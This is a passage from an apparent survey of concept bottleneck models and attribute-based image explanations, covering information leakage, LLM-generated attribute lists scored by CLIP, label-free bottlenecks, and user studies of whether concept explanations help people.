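For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel*, a set of extra yes-or-no units without names that g can use for whatever the concepts don't cover. They also estimate how complete the named list is, with the score

C = I(y; c)/I(y; c, x).

The score is the information about the category in the concepts, divided by the information about it in the concepts and the image together. A score of 1 means the image adds no further information. A user can include the side channel when accuracy matters most, or average it out when the named concepts must account for the whole answer. Interventions still worked with a side channel in Havasi and colleagues' tests on birds and hospital records. Koh and colleagues had worried that they would not, because the side channel might contain the same information as the corrected concept.

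Mahinpei and colleagues had less success with extra units. In their test with the missing third property, they added an unnamed unit to a jointly trained model, but the unit didn't reliably learn that property, and the named scores still leaked. Removing correlations between concept scores didn't stop the leakage, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. They also found that hard concepts, which are yes-or-no, can leak too, since even a modest number of meaningless ones can together describe an image quite well.

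### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts may not be able to recognise reptiles. Researchers must then choose between an inaccurate model and one that also uses unnamed information.

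Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part of the scores must contain what the concepts lack for predicting the category, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage this, the paper adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = the average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after every named concept has been set to its true value. The term penalises the model for wrong answers that remain after this correction. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that it is simpler for f to use a concept's value where interventions place it than for g to store a second copy elsewhere.

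The main test compared two models on CUB, using only 22 concepts. One had a value for each concept plus 500 unnamed units, and was trained with a heavy weight on L_int. The other was an independent bottleneck with only the 22 concepts.

| | With 500 unnamed units | 22 concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC of the concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The model with unnamed units also gained more from interventions. To check whether the two models used the concepts similarly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared their five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the field's own measures, and that a partial explanation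 from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model.

The experiment is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions. The claim about explanations is less well supported. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 22 named concepts can't account for the rise in accuracy from 47.6 to 73.3 per cent. A user who reads the concept list can't tell which answers depended on it and which depended on the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain the task in any model. But a strict bottleneck's answers, even when wrong, follow from concept values the user can see, and someone who wants to check the reasoning may accept lower accuracy for that.

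Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, such as a background that happens to appear often with a category, but sets this aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

### Corrections on unfamiliar pictures

An expert's corrections should be most valuable when a picture is unlike the training images, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still interpret. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that leakage can prevent the corrections from helping. Many recent models represent each concept by a long vector that varies with the image, instead of by one number. An intervention switches the vector from its "absent" version to its "present" version, but both versions still contain other information from the image. If noise has corrupted that information, the corruption remains even after a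 person has corrected every concept, which the researchers call *leakage poisoning*.

An ordinary bottleneck doesn't have this problem, because setting a value to 1 erases whatever the old value contained. With every concept corrected, its accuracy was the same on noisy pictures as on clean ones. When the list of concepts was incomplete, though, that accuracy was low on both.

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to leak only when the leaked information is likely to be reliable. It builds each concept's vector as

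fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × part that depends on the image,

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. If p is 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 and the model keeps 71 per cent of the image-dependent part. If p is 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 and it keeps only 3 per cent. This works because concept predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images.

Using a quarter of CUB's 112 concepts, MixCEM correctly named 74.5 per cent of birds in clean pictures, about the same as the best earlier model that leaks (74.4) and far more than an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck (56.5). With noise in 5 per cent of the pixels and no corrections, it reached 29.7 per cent, compared with 24.1 for the earlier model. Its advantage on noisy pictures was larger after corrections, and this also held for blurred and low-resolution pictures. But corrections didn't always restore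 its accuracy on clean pictures, and the method can't help if the picture is too poor for the expert to judge the concept. The corrections again came from dataset labels.

### Removing a concept for every image

A person can correct f instead of g. If a model relies on a concept that shouldn't matter, a person can set that concept's weight to zero, and the correction applies to all future images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) tested this with people in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method builds a bottleneck from a network that is already trained. It finds a direction for each concept in the network's features, much as TCAV does, measures how far each image lies along those directions, and trains a linear f on these measurements.

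In their study, the training pictures contained a misleading association, such as beds always appearing with dogs, that was absent from the test pictures. People looked at the concepts that counted most towards a category and chose which ones to remove. This pruning improved accuracy on the test pictures without further training or any examples of them. Unlike the intervention tests above, the experiment used real people's judgements. Their task was also easier than correcting individual images, because it is obvious that "dog" should not count towards "bed".

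Pruning a concept can remove only the information in that concept's score. If information about dogs has leaked into the score for "fur" or "blanket", the model may keep using it after "dog" is pruned. The names in a post-hoc bottleneck may also be unreliable. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared several models on CUB, the post-hoc version's concept scores had an average AUC of 63 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary bottleneck.

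### The field in 2026

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80 per cent dealt only with images, but researchers have also built bottlenecks for text, video, medical time series and image generators. Most models still pass continuous scores to a linear f, so small differences between scores can carry information that the attributes don't name.

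Knab and colleagues distinguish *concept semantics*, the choice of concepts and what they mean, from *concept grounding*, the way the model connects those concepts to patterns in the image. Earlier work had often treated the two as one choice, but a model can have a sensible list of concepts and still detect the wrong things. Koh and colleagues took both from dataset labels. Many recent models instead get the list from a language model and use a vision-language model to score how well each concept matches the image, so they don't need hand-made labels.

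These newer models still have the old problems. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that bottleneck models are still less accurate than opaque ones, and that a "linearity problem" lets recent versions bypass the bottleneck entirely. This is probably because two linear steps in a row amount to one. If the concept scores are weighted sums of image features, and each category's score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, then each category's score is also a weighted sum of the features. With enough concepts, the model can reproduce any linear classifier on those features, whatever the concepts are named.

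Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, checked whether the concepts a model used were present in the image, according to human labels. In the models they tested, they often found a trade-off between high accuracy and correct concepts. They propose a measure that gives a model a high score only if it is accurate, uses few concepts per image and is right about the ones it uses. In a user study, this measure matched people's trust more closely than the standard measures did. They trace the problem to zero-shot learning, where training attributes and categories together made methods better at naming categories but worse at detecting attributes.

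## Attribute lists written by language models

Attribute-based systems used to need people to describe every category and to label enough images to train a detector for every attribute, and both jobs were slow. Now a pretrained language model can write the attributes of each category, and a pretrained vision-language model such as CLIP can score how well each phrase fits an image. This makes a vocabulary easy to build for almost any subject, but it also removes the people who would have noticed that a phrase doesn't describe anything visible, or that its score has little to do with its meaning.

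### Classification by description

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which features would help to recognise each category in a photo. The answers form a list of phrases D(c) for each category c. The score of category c for an image x is

s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x),

where the sum runs over the phrases d in the list, |D(c)| is the number of phrases, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between phrase and image. The system chooses the category with the highest average.

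Each phrase includes the category's name, as in "tiger, which has black stripes". Menon and Vondrick added the name because many descriptions are relative. For example, a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant.

Suppose a photograph shows a tiger standing in grass, and each category has three phrases. The similarities here are invented.

| Phrase for tiger | Similarity | Phrase for lion | Similarity |
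|---|---|---|---|
| tiger, which has black stripes | 0.31 | lion, which has a mane | 0.20 |
| tiger, which has orange fur | 0.29 | lion, which has golden fur | 0.27 |
| tiger, which has large claws | 0.24 | lion, which has a tufted tail | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.28 | Average | 0.23 |

The system answers "tiger", and the separate scores explain the answer, with stripes as the main reason. The grass hides the claws, which lowers the average a little. Direct Attribute Prediction multiplies probabilities instead, so one missing attribute could have ruled the tiger out.

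Descriptions raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP on ImageNet from 58.5 per cent with names alone to 63.0 per cent, and on satellite images from 43.8 to 48.9 per cent. The smallest of the eight gains was on CUB's birds, from 52.0 to 52.6 per cent, although birdwatchers rely on this kind of description.

Menon and Vondrick also tested two subjects that became widely known only after CLIP's training, the word game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. They added five pictures of each to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With GPT-3's descriptions, the system found all the new pictures within its top ten results. With only the name "Wordle", it found none of the Wordle pictures. CLIP could hardly have learned what these names meant, so the descriptions must have helped, though ten pictures is a very small test.

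A person can also edit the list. GPT-3's description of a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, and the system did poorly on weddings from other cultures. Accuracy on those weddings rose when Menon and Vondrick added alternatives such as a dashiki or a kimono. Other entries were useless or wrong. GPT-3 described the taste and smell of jackfruit, and it described a wasp for "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter.

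### Random words instead of attributes

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the meaning of the descriptions caused the gains. They replaced GPT-3's phrases with random words and characters, so a prompt might read "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud". Their method, WaffleCLIP, used 30 random phrases per category. The table gives average accuracy over the same eight datasets and includes several further controls.

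| Text added to the category's name | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3 |
| GPT-3's description of the category | 58.6 |
| Random words and characters | 58.6 |
| One random set of GPT-3's phrases, the same for every category | 58.2 |
| GPT-3's description with its words shuffled | 57.6 |
| GPT-3's description of a different category | 55.0 |

Random text did as well as real descriptions. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. The vector for a single prompt depends partly on incidental wording, and averaging over many variants gives a steadier estimate of what the category's name refers to. In the tiger example, "tiger, which has foot loud" might score nearly as high as "tiger, which has black stripes" because both contain "tiger", so a high score for the second prompt is poor evidence that CLIP detected stripes.

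Part of the original gain also came from an uneven comparison. When Roth and colleagues began every prompt with "A photo of a", names alone reached 62.0 per cent on ImageNet and descriptions reached 63.1 per cent, so the advantage of descriptions shrank from 4.5 points to 1.1.

The meaning of the text does have some effect, however. Descriptions of the wrong category reduced average accuracy below that of names alone, but random characters did not. For the birds, though, giving each species another's description did not change accuracy. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual answers than random text did, some for the better and some for the worse.

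Adding a broader word to the prompt helped more reliably than adding fine detail. Roth and colleagues had GPT-3 name what a dataset's categories have in common, which gave prompts such as "A photo of a breed: a boxer", where "breed" makes it clear that "boxer" means the dog. On satellite images, where labels such as "industrial" are vague, adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8 to 48.9 per cent. Combining these broader words with random text gave an average accuracy of 59.5 per cent over the eight datasets, and adding GPT-3's descriptions raised this to 60.2.

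### Taking the name out of the phrases

One way to test how much the class name contributes is to remove it from the descriptions. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, kept the name in a single phrase and left it out of the others. GPT-3's descriptions then improved accuracy over names alone by only about 0.1 points on both ImageNet and the birds, though they still added 2.4 points on satellite images. In another test, the vision model used a language model's descriptions with no names at all, and correctly identified 11.7 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 3.5 per cent of birds. Both figures are well above chance, so the phrases carry some information, but far less than a name does.

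Ma and colleagues argue that descriptions can help if they are well chosen. Their method uses category names to shortlist three categories for an image. It then picks five phrases for each category from a common pool, choosing those that CLIP matches more strongly to labelled sample pictures of that category than to pictures of the other two. Compared with using names alone, adding these phrases to the single name phrase raised accuracy from 51.7 to 53.8 per cent on birds and from 40.9 to 49.9 per cent on satellite images.

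This shows that some phrases separate some categories, but not that their meaning is the reason. The method accepts any phrase whose scores fit the sample pictures, whether or not it is true of the category. When Ma and colleagues selected from a random pool in the same way, accuracy on satellite images was only 40.8 per cent, so the content of the phrases mattered there. On flowers, however, accuracy was 66.1 per cent with the random pool and 66.4 per cent with GPT-3's phrases. The selected phrases could also identify 41.5 per cent of birds when the final score left out the names, but the names had already been used to narrow 200 species to three.

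Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) studied the question another way in *If CLIP Could Talk*, by looking for the text that a vision-language model matches most strongly to a category's pictures. For seven vision-language models on six datasets, they trained a language model to write descriptions and rewarded it for high similarity to the pictures. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the resulting descriptions classified images better than a standard set of 80 generic prompts, and the researchers had ChatGPT sort these descriptions by content.

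For the original CLIP on flowers, 45 per cent of the descriptions contained no information about the flower. A typical one was an instruction to click to enlarge the photo. Of the informative ones, 64 per cent described something other than appearance, such as where a plant grows. For birds, 84 per cent of descriptions were informative with CLIP but only 23 per cent with SigLIP. CLIP learned from web text, which rarely mentions obvious properties, as Parikh and Grauman had objected.

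### Bottlenecks without human labels

Several concept bottleneck models use such lists and scores instead of human labels. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared three of them in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*

| Model | Source of the concept scores | Concepts in the original list for CUB |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo ("language in a bottle") | CLIP's similarity between phrase and image, used directly | at least 2,000 |
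| Label-free CBM | A network trained to reproduce CLIP's similarities | 370 |
| VLG-CBM | A network trained on yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes | 723 |

All three then train a linear layer to predict the category from the scores. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck for the same birds had only 112 concepts. The longer lists included some strange entries even after filtering. Label-free CBM's list for birds included "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is a property of minerals, and VLG-CBM's included "a trackpad or mouse". All three lists included sounds, such as a "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show.

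### Whether the scores match human labels

Debole and colleagues gave every model the attributes that people had already labelled in each dataset, so that poor attribute lists could not lower the scores. The datasets were CUB; CelebA, which contains celebrity faces; and Shapes3d, which contains computer-drawn scenes with coloured objects. The first test compared labels from three vision-language models with the human ones. The third model, LLaVA, answers questions about images. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

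| | Drawn shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The researchers used human labels to decide which of CLIP's similarity scores counted as "yes", which gave CLIP some advantage. The worst results were for plain colours and shapes, even though these must have been common in the models' training data. Debole and colleagues suspect this was because the drawings looked too unlike ordinary photographs.

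The good results on birds warrant some caution because the question to LLaVA included the category's name. With CUB's species-level labels, LLaVA could answer correctly from general knowledge of the species rather than from the image.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, repeated the comparison of the three bottlenecks and added a collection of skin lesions. They also built a hybrid that needs a small number of human labels. It represents each image by a vector z from a vision-language model and predicts each attribute with a *Gaussian process*, a method that bases its prediction on labelled images nearby. The influence of one image on another depends on

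exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ρ²),

where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between their vectors and ρ is a learned scale. This is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at distance ρ and 0.14 at twice that distance. A Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, and the hybrid uses this to choose which attributes a person should label next. Labelling started with 40 images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. That was 0.7 per cent of the training images for the drawn shapes and 7 per cent for the birds.

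Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for the attributes, then the F1 score for the category. Both scores weight every possible answer equally, however rare it is.

| Model | Drawn shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images labelled | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
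| LaBo | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.27 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| Hybrid using CLIP, 340 images labelled | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.80 |

Many of the attribute scores for the three automatic models are not far above 0.44, which is about what a detector would score by always answering "absent" for a yes-or-no attribute present in a fifth of images. Some of these models still predict the category very well. Label-free CBM named birds almost as well as the fully labelled bottleneck did, although its attribute score was only 0.48. All three models predicted the gender recorded for a face almost perfectly but often misjudged the attributes they were supposed to base that prediction on, so their explanations would often give wrong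 reasons for a correct answer.

The two papers report some different numbers. For LaBo on birds, the average AUC for the attributes is 0.25 in the first and 0.66 in the second. But in both papers, VLG-CBM scores well above the other two automatic models on birds and below the ordinary bottleneck.

The hybrid predicted attributes better than all three automatic models on every dataset, and better than an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of labelled images. This suggests that a vision-language model's image vectors contain much of the information about an attribute even when matching the image to the attribute's name fails to retrieve it, and a few hundred human labels can connect that information to the name.

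The original papers reported higher accuracy on birds than the automatic models reached here. Debole and colleagues think this is because the original papers used much longer attribute lists, which carry more information about the category. They cite earlier findings that a larger bottleneck can raise accuracy even if its concepts are meaningless.

They also measured leakage directly, starting with the attributes that correlate least with the category and adding the others one by one. At each step, they trained one simple classifier on the human labels and another on the model's scores, and counted any advantage for the scores as leakage. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage for faces was 0.41 in the ordinary bottleneck, 0.53 in Label-free CBM and 0.92 in VLG-CBM. For birds it was 0.10 in the ordinary bottleneck and at most 0.02 in the three automatic ones. A low figure can also mean that the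 model predicts the category badly.

### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

All these bottlenecks start from words and then look for them in images. Some recent methods reverse the order, as Parikh and Grauman did when they asked people to name splits that a computer had found. The usual tool is now a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on another network's feature vectors. It approximates each vector a as a weighted sum of learned directions,

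a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where the weights z are never negative and nearly all of them are zero for any one image. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to stand for a pattern that recurs across many images, and its weight can serve as a concept score.

The directions have no names at first, so a bottleneck called Discover-then-Name uses CLIP to name each one. Debole and colleagues point out that users of this method can't specify the vocabulary in advance, so a doctor could not ask for a particular list of clinical signs. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis and colleagues (2026) take the features from the network they want to explain, then have a multimodal language model name them and label a selection of images. They report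 higher accuracy than earlier bottlenecks when each decision uses the same number of concepts, and better concept predictions.

Starting from a network's own features avoids concepts the network never learned, such as a bird's voice, but some features may have no good name. A feature might respond to yellow feathers beside black ones, for example. "Yellow" is too broad, and "goldfinch" names a category instead of a reason. Parikh and Grauman's annotators could reject a split they had no word for, but a program that picks the closest available word always returns one. Bau and colleagues' method did this with the unit it labelled "crosswalk".

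Each remedy has a drawback. Dropping the feature may lower accuracy, as leaving out unnamed splits did in 2011. Keeping it under an approximate name makes the explanation misleading, and keeping it without a name leaves part of the answer unexplained. A longer phrase, such as "yellow feathers beside black ones", may solve the problem for this feature, but someone still has to test whether the feature responds to new pictures that fit the phrase and not to others.

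### Descriptions in free text

Current multimodal models accept and produce whole sentences, so neither the person nor the model has to keep to a fixed list. A person can tell the model that the stripes in a picture are the shadow of a fence, which no list of bird or animal attributes would have covered. The model can mention a detail that matters in only one photograph. But free text has no fixed set of scores and weights for a person to inspect.

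*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* describes a compromise called LangCBM. A vision-language model writes a description of the visual concepts in an image, then a simpler second stage extracts concept values from this text and predicts the category. Researchers train the model on example descriptions and can then train it further with rewards. The paper reports that LangCBM's concept and category accuracy is competitive with that of other bottlenecks, and that its accuracy is high after interventions such as people's corrections.

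Accuracy after interventions is evidence that the category depends on the extracted concepts, but not that the description depends on the visible details it mentions. The model might recognise the species first and then list the attributes that usually go with it, as an ordinary bottleneck might.

The link between a model's answer and its reason is even weaker when it gives both in the same reply. A reason that comes after the answer can't have influenced it, although it may correctly describe what did. A reason that comes first may influence the answer, but the model can also use anything else in the image. Two kinds of experiment can separate these cases. One changes the attribute in the picture, as Li and colleagues' agent did in 2025 to test what image classifiers relied on. If a model says it recognised a tiger by its stripes, removing the stripes should at least make that answer less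 likely. The other keeps the picture the same and changes the written reason before the model answers. If the answer stays the same however the reason is changed, the model did not base it on those words.

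## What studies with people show about attribute explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to its reader, who may not recognise the attributes it names or may accept a wrong answer because the reason sounds sensible. Only experiments with people can show whether this happens, and their results depend on which outcome the researchers measure.

| Outcome | What it means |
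|---|---|
| Liking | People prefer one kind of explanation to another |
| Recognition | They can tell which of the named attributes are in the picture |
| Prediction | They can work out what the model will answer |
| Fault-finding | They notice that the model relies on something it shouldn't |
| Decisions | They do a task better with the model's help |
| Appropriate trust | They accept the model's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong |

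Success on one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee success on another. People showed that they understood the words when they picked out an image from its relative description in 2011, and when they matched pictures to the descriptions on a failure sheet, but they didn't have to make a decision with a model's help in either test.

### What people like and want

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Some knew almost nothing about birds and others worked with them, and their knowledge of AI varied just as widely. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock explanations for three of its real identifications, one correct and two wrong. They showed the users four kinds of explanation: heat maps, similar training photographs, lists of concepts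 with numerical weights, and *prototypes*, which match parts of the bird to parts of birds in training photographs.

Most participants liked the concept lists, because birdwatchers also teach each other by naming parts and colours. But several found "long beak" and "white body" too general, and wanted birdwatchers' terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". Others did not know whether a weight of 1.7 was high or low. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose prototypes as their favourite, often because the boxes showed where to look. The researchers therefore suggest combining prototypes with concepts, so that a user could tap a box and read a phrase such as "white stripes across the folded wing".

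Fourteen participants also wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. Parikh's grid of uses has no cell for people learning from the machine. Seven participants would have used explanations to decide when to believe the app, and some wanted to know how to take photographs that it could identify more easily.

These are opinions about mock-ups, so they can't show whether the explanations would have worked. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would mislead people learning about birds. Two asked whether the app would really recognise the concepts first or whether a separate program would add them afterwards.

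People also value explanations enough to give up some accuracy for them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested heat maps and prototypes with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the study. Giving up that much accuracy is reasonable only if the explanations help people in some other way.

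### Recognising concepts and predicting the answer

*ConEx* (2026), which presents a method for explaining images with concept-based heat maps, tests whether people recognise the concepts. Participants see a picture with one concept highlighted and choose the matching concept from five candidates. They also describe each concept they recognise in one or two words. The researchers then measure whether different people use similar words for the same concept and different words for different concepts. This resembles Parikh and Grauman's check of how often workers gave a split the same name.

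Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how recognition changes with the number of concepts. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and split them into four groups. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth received ten example images for each possible answer.

For each of ten pictures, participants in the concept groups marked which concepts were present. The interface added up the weights of the marked concepts to score each of four scene types. Participants then chose the type they thought the model had predicted.

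| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people marked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the second row counts the scene that scored highest given the participant's marks. Guessing among four scenes would give 25 per cent, so both kinds of explanation helped. But concepts had only a small advantage over examples, and the results varied widely between participants. The examples also took less time.

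The researchers used only pictures for which the dataset's concept labels led to the model's answer, so anyone who marked the concepts exactly as the dataset did would have scored 100 per cent. The actual score was about 64 per cent, entirely because people's marks differed from the labels. Some differences were probably oversights, and others may have been reasonable disagreements about whether an object was visible or what to call it.

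Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants how many concepts an explanation should have, and showed them how often explanations of each length matched the model. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. Many bottleneck models use far more, sometimes thousands.

Results for text have been better. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants used concept explanations to infer the outputs of text classifiers. With the paper's method, they were right 98.3 per cent of the time on one task and 86.7 per cent on another, compared with 83.3 and 78.3 per cent with an earlier concept method. Participants did better with either method than without explanations.

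If people see the explanation for an image while predicting the model's output on it, the explanation may give away the answer. One that mentions a bathtub suggests "bathroom", even to someone who has learned nothing about the model. *VisionLogic* (2025) avoids this with a stricter design that Colin and colleagues proposed in 2022. Participants study sets of 5, 10 and 15 images with the model's decisions and explanations, then predict its decisions for seven new images without explanations.

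### When the explanation itself is unreliable

Many methods for explaining a trained network need a *probe dataset*, a separate collection of pictures with concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the same scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and often got different reasons for the same category. Readers could not overcome this problem by looking more carefully at the explanations.

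The main concepts for an ice hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20K, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. "Dog" was among the main reasons for "cornfield" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent in ADE20K. Network Dissection, which labels a network's units, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset. It labelled one unit a "pool table" detector with one dataset and a "horse" detector with the other.

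A concept may also be harder to detect than the category it is supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two using average precision, which is high when a detector ranks pictures that contain something above pictures that don't. This measure depends on how common the thing is, so they adjusted every score to the same frequency. The median score was 2.3 per cent for CUB's concepts and 65.9 per cent for its bird species. For scenes, it was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for categories.

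One method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all harder to detect than a bathroom. It is therefore doubtful that the network recognised those objects first and inferred the bathroom from them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the concept detectors were simple linear models built on a general-purpose network, while the category figures came from networks trained for those categories. However, features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. Errors in CUB's attribute labels may also have lowered the scores for bird concepts.

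### Finding a model's faults

If a classifier relies on a *spurious* cue, one with no connection to the task, an explanation should reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with models they had deliberately made faulty by adding a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one category. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures made it choose that category more than 85 per cent of the time.

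They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog breed classifiers. The researchers warned some participants but not others that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median rating for faulty models.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
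|---|---|---|
| None, only the model's predictions | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people had become less confident in it but had not clearly rejected it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept, rated it below the middle. People in the same position gave a sound model a 3, only one point higher.

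TCAV's advantage comes from testing concepts that someone has chosen, so it can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if somebody thinks to test for tags. In experiments with X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found that it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those cues. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. TCAV had difficulty with the blurred background even when they tested for it.

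Whether people recommend a model is also an indirect measure of whether they have found a fault in it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies recommended models they knew to be biased, so the researchers asked participants directly which attributes mattered to a classifier.

The pictures showed two kinds of invented animal, built from blocks, that differed in the position of their legs. Where the leg positions overlapped, colour gave a further clue, which the classifier learned to use. It also relied somewhat on block shape, but not consistently on the background or the animals' posture. Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

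One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the classifier assigned them to one animal or the other. A second group saw *counterfactuals*, pictures altered step by step to change the classifier's answer. A third saw concepts extracted automatically from the network, each shown as highlighted regions in several pictures. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, leaving 192 of 240 participants. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

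| Attribute | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The simple grid did far better than concepts and about as well as counterfactuals overall. Sixt and colleagues predicted before the study that concepts would do worse than the grid, because the same pixels show both an animal's colour and the shape of its blocks, and highlighting them can't show the viewer which of the two matters.

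However, these concepts had no names. The words "blue" and "round" would have distinguished two properties of the same region, so the result is stronger evidence against highlighted regions than against attribute words. It also means that attribute explanations should do at least as well as a grid of sorted model outputs, which anyone who can run the model can make.

### Making better decisions

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied concept bottleneck models as a second opinion. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed 70 per cent of these photographs correctly. Everyone could change the concept values with sliders and watch the diagnosis update.

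Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders and averaged 78.6 per cent correct, while the other five averaged 78.0 per cent. On photographs where doctors changed a value, they had agreed with the model's first answer only 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent on the rest. Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders helped people adjust their trust to the model's true accuracy. The doctors may equally have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. Since everyone saw the concepts, the study can't show whether the concepts themselves helped.

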